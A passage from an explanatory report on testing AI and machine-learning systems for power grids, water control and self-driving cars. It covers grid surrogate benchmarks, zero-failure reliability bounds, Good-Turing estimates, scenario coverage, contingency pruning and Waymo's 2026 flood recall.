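| 54,000, all intact | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
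| 54,000, half with one out | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 |
| 54,000, with none, one or two out | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| 18,000, with none, one or two out | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 54,000, all at or close to the limit | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

For the network trained on the intact grid, losing one component raised the mismatch about 26-fold. Adding single outages to the training data cut that mismatch by a factor of 12. It also improved results for double outages, which were not in the training data, but slightly increased the mismatch on the intact grid. Variety mattered more than volume here, since the network handled a missing component much better after training on 18,000 cases with outages than after training on 54,000 cases without any.

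Errors at the limit were harder to reduce. When Rivera and colleagues made 10% of the training cases limit cases, CANOS-PF did not improve on them, although another network did. When half the training cases were at or close to the limit, the mismatch fell to 0.43 at the limit but rose to 0.12 on the intact grid. Training only on such cases (last row) gave the best result at the limit but made the network more than ten times worse under ordinary conditions.

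Even the best of these figures is thousands of times larger than Newton-Raphson's mismatch of around 0.000004 on this grid. However, from a standard starting guess, Newton-Raphson converged on only 66% of the 118-bus test cases. CANOS-PF wasn't clearly faster. With one component out, it took 36 ms per case on a graphics processor, while Newton-Raphson took 16 ms on an ordinary processor for the cases that converged. A second network, PowerFlowNet, needed only about 6 ms, but its average mismatch was at least 0.32 in every setting that Rivera and colleagues reported for this grid.

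Average mismatch increased most when the grid size changed. After training on the 118-bus grid with up to two outages, CANOS-PF had an average mismatch of 0.040 on the same grid with no outages, 1.7 on a 57-bus grid and 23 on a 500-bus grid. This matters less to an operator who uses a surrogate on only one network than to anyone hoping to train on small public test grids and deploy on a large real one, because solved training cases for large grids take a lot of computation to produce.

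*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a later study from the same MIT group, tests several ways to improve how models trained on smaller grids perform on a 500-bus grid. Training to minimise the power mismatch directly, instead of copying a solver's answers, helped the two models previously trained only to copy them. It did not help CANOS-PF in the same way, because that model's usual training already included a penalty for mismatch. Training on 30-, 57- and 118-bus grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone.

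The most effective change for CANOS-PF was to multiply the electrical properties of each line by a random factor during training, which reduced its average mismatch on the 500-bus grid by 55%. In the original data, each line always had the same properties, so a model could fit those particular numbers without learning how power flow depends on them. A third model, which doesn't take line properties as input, did not improve significantly.

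Randomly removing two more lines or generators from each training case gave inconsistent results and made CANOS-PF and PowerFlowNet worse in some settings. This doesn't contradict the benefit Rivera and colleagues found, because the training cases here already contained up to two outages, and nobody checked whether the extra removals had split the grid in two or left it unable to meet demand.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports that eight neural networks trained on the original layout of a 14-bus grid did worse when both the layout and the demand changed than when only the layout changed. Its main pass mark, practical feasibility, is generous. It allows a typical power mismatch of up to twice the typical load, and line flow errors as large as the typical flow. Across 50 layouts with the usual demand patterns, between 10% and 22% of each network's answers passed. With new demand patterns on the 20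 layouts furthest from the original, none of the eight networks produced an answer that passed.

Training on a mixture of all 50 layouts raised the pass rate slightly for two graph-based networks and lowered it for the other six, in some cases from about 20% to 6%. All the networks trained for the same number of passes through their data, so some may have needed longer to learn a harder task. Under the layout change, the two networks trained with physical equations had pass rates of 19% and 22%, similar to a plain network's 21%.

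### Detecting and locating faults

Protection relays have to decide within a fraction of a second whether a line has a fault and should be disconnected. If a learned relay misses a fault, the fault can damage equipment, and if the relay reacts to ordinary switching, it can disconnect a healthy line. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compares models for this job on simulated current and voltage waveforms from four grids with voltages between 20 and 345 kilovolts. The models receive 50-millisecond windows sampled 9,600 times a second.

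Oelhaf and colleagues never split a simulated event between the training and test data, because windows from the same event overlap heavily. They test each model on held-out events of the same kind, then on a shifted set where the grid's operating state is fixed and the fault's properties change in predetermined steps.

Models failed on the shifted set in ways that did not show up in the ordinary test. They also transferred to a different grid much better at detecting faults than at locating them. This is probably because most faults disturb the current sharply on any grid, while the link between the waveform and the distance to the fault depends on the line, and the reference models received no line data.

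A lower error on the shifted set would be weak evidence of robustness, because the two sets can differ in difficulty. Depending on the task, the shifted set may contain other fault types, other fault positions along the line or a different share of windows without an event. For example, a model that has learned nothing and always places the fault halfway along the line has an average error of 25% of the line's length if the faults in the ordinary test are spread evenly. If the shifted set has faults only at 25%, 50% and 75%, its average error falls to about 17%. Oelhaf and colleagues include a trivial baseline like this, and a model's score on each set should be compared with that baseline before its scores on the two sets are compared with each other.

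The benchmark doesn't test everything a relay has to do. When a model is given measurements from only one line, that line is always the one with the fault, so the test doesn't show whether a relay on a neighbouring line would correctly stay closed. The benchmark also includes no simulations of a grid without events. Its quiet windows all come from just before or after an event, whereas a real relay spends nearly all its time in conditions where the right decision is to do nothing.

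### Forecasting demand when habits or weather change

In spring 2020, governments closed offices, schools and many shops, and electricity demand fell in many countries. Demand forecasters faced a concept shift like the one in the suburb with new electric cars, but it arrived within days.

A forecasting model's error after such a change depends largely on its inputs. Suppose the closures cut a city's weekday demand from 1,000 MW to 850 MW. A model that uses only the hour, the day of the week and the temperature would keep predicting 1,000 MW, about 18% too much, until someone retrained it. A model that also uses yesterday's demand could correct most of that error by the second day, although it might make new errors when shops reopened.

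To measure how a forecasting model handles a change in conditions, developers need to test it in date order. They train the model on records up to the day before the change, forecast the next day, add that day's records and repeat. The error in each week after the change shows how large the first mistakes were and how long the model took to recover.

Rare weather allows a more controlled test because developers can withhold it from training. They choose a threshold, such as −5 °C, find every cold spell in the records that went below it, and set some aside for testing. They then train one version of the model without any of these cold spells and a second version with the ones not set aside. They remove the same number of ordinary days from the second version's training data, so both versions train on the same amount of data.

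Suppose a model trained without cold spells is wrong by 9% in the test spells, and a version trained with some cold spells is wrong by 5%. About four percentage points of the first version's error come from the missing examples. The other five remain even with those examples, because cold days are hard to forecast. Developers have to remove whole spells from the training data instead of single hours, because neighbouring hours are so similar. If they have only a handful of spells, they should also swap the training and test spells and repeat the test.

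The column for cases at the limit in the CANOS-PF table comes from a test similar in design. Researchers can generate as many of those cases as they want with a power-flow solver, but a weather record limits them to the cold spells it contains. Withholding the days below −5 °C measures how well a model extrapolates from −4 °C to perhaps −12 °C. Researchers still have to judge whether it would extrapolate as far as −18 °C.

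### Controllers

A power-flow surrogate calculates each case separately, but a controller's mistakes can accumulate. If a controller empties a battery in the evening, for example, the battery will have no charge left for a power cut at three in the morning. Researchers have used simulated grids to study this problem for some years, notably in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests organised by the French grid operator RTE, where software agents had to keep a grid running as conditions changed.

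*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides five control tasks for reinforcement learning and out-of-distribution stress conditions. In one task, an agent schedules 54 generators on a 118-bus grid in half-hour steps over a day. In another, it runs a data centre's power supply in five-minute steps, using solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a grid connection that can fail. The other three tasks cover market bidding, flexible customers and a group of small devices that share a local network.

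The agent earns a reward for meeting its operating goal, such as low cost or low losses. The benchmark records breaches of the limits separately, as safety costs. The breaches are overloaded lines and reserve shortfalls in the generator task, and power imbalance, overheated servers and unfinished work in the data centre task.

A single combined score would make a stress test hard to interpret. On a day of very high demand, an agent that keeps using cheap distant generators may earn a better reward than one that pays for local power, just as the simple neural network's impossible plans looked 29% cheaper. With separate figures, an engineer can see that the first agent saved money by overloading lines. But these figures cover only what the simulation calculates. The generator task uses the DC approximation, which holds the size of every voltage fixed, so an agent could pass it with settings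 that would cause low voltages on a real grid.

Long tasks also need scoring over the whole run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaching a limit in each five-minute step, and the steps are independent, it will have at least one breach on about 25% of days (1 − 0.999²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.25). Under stress the breaches would probably cluster, because an early mistake leaves less battery charge or reserve for later hours.

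### Which changes did most damage, and which remedies worked

The studies use different grids and measures, so their figures don't form a single ranking, but the increases in error differ greatly in size. More variable demand within the same limits typically doubled or tripled the errors of the optimal-power-flow models. An outage missing from the training data multiplied the mismatch of the best power-flow network by 26, and a move to a larger grid multiplied it by several hundred. The increase in the severe test on the 118-bus grid falls between these and has two causes, which the test did not separate.

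The remedies that worked best either added the expected kind of change to the training data or corrected the output using the grid's current equations and limits. Making the network larger helped much less. On the 118-bus AC problem, Liu and colleagues found that a network with four layers of 512 units was less accurate than one with four layers of 128, despite using nearly five times as much computation. Both were tested only on demand similar to that in the training data.

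Training models on physical constraints gave mixed results, perhaps depending on which constraints were used. Power must balance at every bus on any grid, and training on this rule helped two of the three models transfer to the 500-bus grid. Operating limits vary between grids and over time, so a model trained to stay within one set of limits can violate another.

None of these grid studies covers cases where the grid has no acceptable solution. Liu and colleagues discarded cases that their solver couldn't solve, Rivera and colleagues accepted only solved ones, and *Beyond Accuracy* keeps its changes in demand moderate so that the cases stay solvable. In a severe emergency it may be impossible to meet all demand, so operators have to disconnect some customers. Newton-Raphson would fail to converge, which at least alerts the engineer to a problem but doesn't explain it. A neural network would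 still return a complete set of voltages. Rivera and colleagues list detecting such cases as an open problem, with no benchmark yet to measure it.

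## Why a run of successful tests cannot rule out rare failures

The surrogate models in the grid benchmarks made errors often enough for researchers to measure them. A controller that is nearly ready for use should fail so rarely that its tests contain no failures. Its developers then have to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unreliable system can easily pass a short test. One that fails once in 100 trials has a 61% chance of getting through 50 of them. To put an upper limit on *p*, statisticians find the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

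(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failure-free trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.3%. The true value may be much lower, even zero. The 95% means that a system with a failure probability above this limit would fail at least once in at least 95% of such sets of 1,000 trials. It is not the probability that the system's true failure probability is below 0.3%. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%, and developers would need almost 60% more trials, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.3%.

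Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

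Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, because the precision depends on how many failures occur. With *x* failures, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x times the estimated rate. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

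The same arithmetic applies to a pump or grid controller. If the operator allows one failure in 1,000 years, 3/n must be at most 1/1,000, so the tests must cover 3,000 years of operation without a failure. Testing at 100 independent sites would take 30 years.

### Safety targets and test lengths

Engineering standards set such targets through safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, a standard used across many industries, has four levels. The table shows their limits, as listed by Lohn, for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. It also shows how many clean trials the 3/n rule requires for each level.

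| Level | Highest failure probability per use | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite an even stricter target for a proposed British nuclear reactor, whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Showing by testing that the system met this target would take three billion trials without a failure.

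For functions that work continuously, standards limit failures per hour. In aviation, the limits range from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion. Lohn compared them with the best image classifiers of 2020, which got more than one image in 100 wrong. A classifier processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the most lenient aviation limit. The comparison is harsh, because driving software combines many images and one wrong label rarely causes a crash. But it does show that a good score on a held-out test set of 10,000 images is little evidence about failures at the rates these standards use.

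Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before they faced it with neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

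Butler and Finelli found a partial solution for systems that make few decisions and run quickly in a test. A pump controller that decides once an hour makes 8.8 million decisions in 1,000 years. Its developers would need about 26 million clean trials, which would take a month at a tenth of a second each. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that by 2011 cheaper computing had made very long simulated test runs practical. The results then depend on the accuracy of the simulator and of the program that marks each answer right or wrong. Testing decisions one at a time also misses mistakes that accumulate across decisions.

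Engineers can also try to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. If three programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing whether failures are independent requires looking for joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder for everyone. Two demand forecasters trained on the same mild winters would probably both be wrong in the same cold snap.

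Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, turned the question around and asked how long a system with a clean record will keep working. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system survives a further time *t*, after t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A controller that has run for 20 years without failing has an even chance of lasting another 20. Its chance of running without a failure is as high as 95% only for the next year or so.

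### What the bound assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent, the system doesn't change, and the tests are drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. All three assumptions can fail in infrastructure.

Thirty years at 100 sites count as 3,000 trials only if the sites fail independently. Suppose the controller fails only in a heatwave that comes once in 50 years on average and covers the whole region, so that all 100 sites fail together. The chance of 30 years without such a heatwave is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%, so the operator would more likely than not record 3,000 failure-free site-years. Yet each site would fail once in 50 years on average, which is 20 times the allowed rate of once in 1,000 years. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for doubt about independence by using a model in which a failure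 can change the chance that the next run fails.

Software updates violate the assumption that the system stays unchanged. If the developer retrains the controller every month, 100 sites provide only about eight site-years of evidence for each version. With no failures, the upper limit is then 0.36 failures per site per year, or about one every three years. There is reason to count only the current version's record even when an update fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and retraining a neural network can alter its output on inputs unrelated to the fault.

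Even when every fix works, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first and the rest take longer to find. In test records of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

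Distribution shift breaks the premise that the tests come from the conditions of use. If the tests omit conditions that make up a share *w* of real use, they put no limit on failures in those conditions. The controller might fail every time. The upper limit on its overall failure probability becomes

(1 − w) · 3/n + w.

More testing lowers the limit on failures under tested conditions, but it can't reduce the uncertainty from conditions the tests left out. Suppose 2% of days are severely cold and none of the test days was. After 10,000 test days without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. The correct limit is slightly over 2%, because the controller could fail on every cold day. If it actually fails on a tenth of them, its failure rate is 0.2%, almost seven times the limit its developers would report. If operating conditions were easier than test conditions,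 the rule would be too cautious instead, but operators can't count on that.

### Estimating what the records have missed

Operators don't know *w*, because it covers things they haven't seen. They can estimate part of it from how often their records contain one-off events. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a log of *N* events, let N₁ be the number of events whose type appears exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new type is

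N₁ / N.

If a control room has logged 10,000 anomalies and 400 of them are the only one of their type, the next anomaly has about a 4% chance of being of a new type. This is because an entry removed from the log at random has a 4% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. At ten anomalies a day, the control room should expect a new type every two or three days at first.

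Like the zero-failure bound, this estimate assumes that future anomalies come from the same source as past ones. It also depends on how staff label events. If they file every breaker fault under one heading, few types will appear only once and the estimate will be close to zero, but it will rise if they record faults in rain and snow separately. The estimate also measures only the chance of a new type of event, which may be harmless. Still, a log full of one-off events is good evidence that a test suite built from it is incomplete.

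Rarity also makes it harder to train a system to avoid the failures. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, name this problem and describe it mathematically. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections computed from its training examples. Suppose only a share ρ of driving examples is relevant to avoiding crashes, and the corrections from the other, ordinary examples average out to zero but still add noise. Liu and Feng show that this noise makes the variance of the average correction at least 1/ρ times what it would be without the ordinary examples. With one relevant example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as high. The result assumes that corrections from ordinary and relevant examples are of similar size, which is most plausible early in training.

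Liu and Feng distinguish this problem from the curse of dimensionality, in which data become sparse because a system has many inputs. Deep learning has coped well with many inputs, but it needs informative examples. Their first remedy is to train the network only on critical events, including near misses as well as crashes. But someone has to decide which events are critical, which is hard for dangers nobody has encountered. For testing, importance sampling can reduce the number of trials by drawing dangerous cases more often and correcting the results for this afterwards.

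### Adding evidence from before the tests

Developers usually know something about a system before trials begin, but the 3/n rule does not use that knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) includes it through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the rate for human drivers. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car.

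When there are no failures, the least favourable distribution is simple. It puts the stated confidence θ on a death rate exactly at the target ε, and all the rest just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the car is better than *p* are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

To claim with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, needs 69 million failure-free miles to reach that level. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

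The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence still comes from the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a pump controller, this could be a separate device that enforces fixed pressure limits. Its rules don't depend on training data, so unfamiliar weather doesn't weaken them as long as the sensors work. But high initial confidence needs strong support. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident probability often prove wrong.

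### Fleet mileage and deaths

Another reply is to drive the miles needed. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 test cars, and Waymo now has about 4,000. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter. By Waymo's count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

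That comes to about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's own rate to within about 15%. The human rate is less certain because Waymo applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers don't report, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to roughly three quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study of about 50 million of the earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Clubic reports that the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

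The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's total would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, described in Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but a fair comparison would include this death because the human rate also counts people killed in crashes that someone else caused.

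If that were the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a one-in-five chance of causing one death or none over that distance. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

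The comparison has other problems. Waymo's figures combine many versions of the software and cover city streets in five metropolitan areas, while the national rate includes country roads and motorways. If only the latest 50 million miles applied to the current version, no deaths in those miles would give an upper limit of six deaths per 100 million miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the fleet's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Human-driven cars always have at least one person inside who could be killed, so part of any difference in deaths per mile would come from Waymo's empty cars rather than better driving.

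### Minor events as a guide to serious ones

Since deaths are too rare to count, it is tempting to infer them from injuries. The reasoning is

P(serious event) = P(minor event) × P(serious event | minor event).

Frequent events give a good estimate of the first factor. The second usually comes from experience with human operators, and automation can change it. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so the share of its injury crashes that are serious is less than a third of the human share. Using the human share would have overestimated the serious harm. It could also underestimate the serious harm from a pump controller that smooths out small pressure dips every day but lets the water tower run dry in a long power cut.

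Some minor events are poor indicators of safety. Test drivers take over from a self-driving car when they think it is about to make a mistake, and companies have published how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong, and possibly dangerous, to treat these figures as a measure of safety. A company can improve its figures by discouraging takeovers. As the car gets better, its test driver may also trust it more and react more slowly when it fails.

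Records of minor events also need enough detail to show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. The errors could all be needless braking or all be missed dangers. They found that when the log doesn't distinguish the two, even analysis meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

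Fleet evidence also arrives only after release. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a developer expands a fleet in stages, and each stage depends on how much safe operation the earlier stages provided. This suits cars, and perhaps pump controllers that many water companies install in similar form, but it helps little with software that runs a whole grid. Texas has one ERCOT control room, so a year of use there adds one year of evidence.

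## Choosing test scenarios and measuring coverage

An operator with one control room can't wait for every kind of emergency to appear in its records, so it has to construct emergencies for testing. Each test scenario specifies a starting state, one or more disturbances and a pass criterion. In a scenario for an AI pump controller, the water tower might be 40% full at 6 p.m. on a hot weekday when the northern pumping station loses power for three hours, and the pressure must stay above 1.5 bar at every hydrant. "A power cut" would be too vague. Starting with the tower at 20% creates another scenario, which the controller may fail.

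Coverage is the share of conditions in a defined set that have been tested. It depends heavily on how the set is defined, so a test suite can cover 100% of a short list and still miss a condition that later causes an accident.

### Where scenarios come from

Past extremes are the easiest source of test scenarios. Developers can replay the weather and demand from the worst cold spell on record and see what the AI would have done. Real events also contain combinations that testers might not think of, such as ice on the power lines in a week when half the repair crews are ill. But the system has changed since those events, so developers adjust the record, for example by adding demand from today's heat pumps. They often make the weather a few degrees colder as well.

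Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards. For the pump controller, one harm is dirty groundwater entering a main. That requires low pressure, which could come from too little pumping or an empty tower. Analysts then take each command the controller can give and ask how it could contribute. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they consider four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too short or too long a time. Each dangerous possibility becomes a scenario. The method can find accidents that have never happened, but only through mechanisms the analysts understand. A neural network's misreading of one odd demand curve would not appear on a diagram as a broken part.

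Developers can also list the quantities that matter, choose several values for each and combine them systematically. Rivera and colleagues did this by varying demand and removing up to two components from each grid, and Waymo generates artificial driving scenes. This method produces combinations nobody would have thought of, but many are irrelevant and some are impossible.

Finally, people who know the system can invent scenarios. A pump operator may remember a valve that sticks after a dry summer, and a firefighter knows how much water a warehouse fire takes. They supply details that no table of variables contains, but they may think mostly of emergencies they remember.

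In *A scoping review and stress testing framework for High Impact Low Probability*, Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes (2026) reviewed academic stress tests of energy, water, transport and other infrastructure. They found that existing methods rely mainly on scenarios built around a hazard, such as an earthquake, and usually cover only one sector. Few involve the people who would have to respond. Starting from a hazard can miss disasters with small causes. Cheshomi and colleagues mention the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, a local disruption that affected supply chains worldwide. Testers can avoid this problem by starting from the loss of a function, such as six hours without mobile data, whatever the cause.

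### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with accidents that happen even though the sensors and software work as designed. These accidents happen because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because someone misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The same division works for the pump controller.

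| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | One pump trips on an ordinary evening, and tests have confirmed that the controller starts the spare | A long power cut empties the tower, and the developers are working on a fix |
| **Unknown** | A festival doubles demand at midnight. Nobody has considered it, but the controller would cope | A replacement flow meter lags by ten minutes on a very hot day. Nobody has considered it, and the controller would empty the tower |

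Developers try to reduce hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, they can change the software or bar the system from running in those conditions, then test again. For unknown hazards, they have to keep searching and argue that they now find new ones rarely enough.

The classification depends on who is doing the testing as well as on the system. A scenario unknown to the software team can be obvious to the local fire service. A software update can also change the classification, since it may make a previously safe scenario hazardous. The standard helps developers organise their search for unknown scenarios, but it doesn't measure how many are left to find, because nobody can count them.

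### Measuring coverage of combinations

Combinatorial coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests has combined the values on a list. Testers choose the factors, divide each into a few values and count the combinations of *t* factors at a time:

*t*-way coverage = combinations of *t* values that occur in at least one test / all possible combinations of *t* values.

Testers leave out impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C. The coverage formula uses *t* for the number of factors considered together. With *t* = 1, it checks only that every value of each factor appears in at least one scenario. With *t* = 2, it checks that every possible pair of values from two different factors appears together in at least one scenario.

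Suppose a car's testers consider three factors with two values each, and run four tests.

| Test | Road | Speed limit | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dry | 25 mph | Day |
| B | Dry | 40 mph | Night |
| C | Flooded | 25 mph | Night |
| D | Flooded | 40 mph | Day |

The tests contain all 12 possible pairs of values, so two-way coverage is 100%. But they contain only four of the eight possible triples, so three-way coverage is 50%. One of the missing triples is a flooded 40 mph road at night.

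When there are many factors, covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. Ten factors with four values each have over a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

Engineers accept this shortcut for conventional software because many of its faults appear when just one or two settings take particular values. They have less reason to expect this of a neural network, because its output can depend on thousands of inputs at once.

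Coverage also depends on which values are chosen. "Flooded" could mean a shallow puddle or a metre of fast-moving water, and one test in a puddle would count as covering both. The formula also gives equal weight to common, rare, harmless and deadly combinations. It counts only whether a test took place, so if the pass criterion is wrong, an unsafe system can pass every test in a suite with full coverage.

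### Power lines and multiple outages

Engineers who apply the N-1 criterion test each single loss. Once they add multiple losses, the list grows very quickly, because the number of ways to lose *k* lines out of *n* is

n! / [k! (n − k)!].

The table applies this to a grid with 1,000 lines and assumes, for illustration, that one calculation takes a tenth of a second.

| Lines out at once | Cases | Time on one processor |
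|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 14 hours |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 192 days |
| 4 | about 41.4 billion | about 131 years |

A thousand processors would finish the triples in under five hours. But those calculations cover only one level of demand and one pattern of generation, and both change through the day. Checking just the pairs for every hour of a year would take 4.4 billion calculations. The order of failures can also matter, because operators may adjust the generators between the first outage and the second.

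Engineers therefore prune the list. They keep combinations with a common cause and drop pairs so far apart that they barely affect each other. They may also run every pair through the fast DC approximation and use the full AC calculation only for those that come close to a limit. But the approximation holds voltage magnitudes fixed, so it can miss a pair of outages that would leave the voltage far too low.

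Some pruning rules also assume that if losing two lines together is dangerous, losing either one alone will bring some line close to its limit. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 180 MW between two cities. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, within their limits. An engineer who studies only pairs in which a single outage loads some line above 95% of its rating would skip every pair of these lines. Yet if any two fail, the last one has to carry all 180 MW, 80 MW more than its rating.

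Dropping improbable pairs is safe only if engineers have estimated the probabilities correctly. If each line fails on one day in 1,000 and failures are independent, two particular lines will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one severe storm arrives each year and each line has a 10% chance of failing in it, both lines will fail together in 1% of storms, or about once a century. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate that risk by a factor of at least 27.

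Pruning rules also keep the outages that are most severe for the grid, which may not be the ones a surrogate model predicts least accurately. A screening program would discard the loss of a lightly loaded line, even if the model's training data contained no such outage. Tests of a surrogate therefore need to include cases unlike the model's training data as well as severe outages.

Testers can also check a pruning rule by testing a random sample of the pairs it removed. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the removed pairs would fail. In a grid with half a million pairs, up to about 500 dangerous ones could still have been removed.

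### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Testers of road vehicles have no parts list to start from, so they depend more on which factors they choose. Waymo recalled its driving software at least four times in 2026. In the United States, manufacturers file recall reports with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so its accounts of these recalls are Waymo's own.

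The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. Waymo described the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" for such water. WPXI (2026), an American television station, reports that the car was in San Antonio, where floodwater swept it into a creek, and that crews recovered it four days later. WPXI also reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April.

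The car had detected the hazard, so it could have passed a test of perception alone. The defect was in its response and depended on the combination of water and road type. A test suite with flooded 25 mph streets and dry 40 mph roads would include flooding and 40 mph roads, but not flooded 40 mph roads. The car would have passed even a test with the right combination if the criterion were only that it detect the water and slow down.

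The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more flood-prone conditions from the cars' operating domain. That can reduce the risk before engineers correct the software, but it relies on predicting when and where a road will flood. In a later letter, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development.

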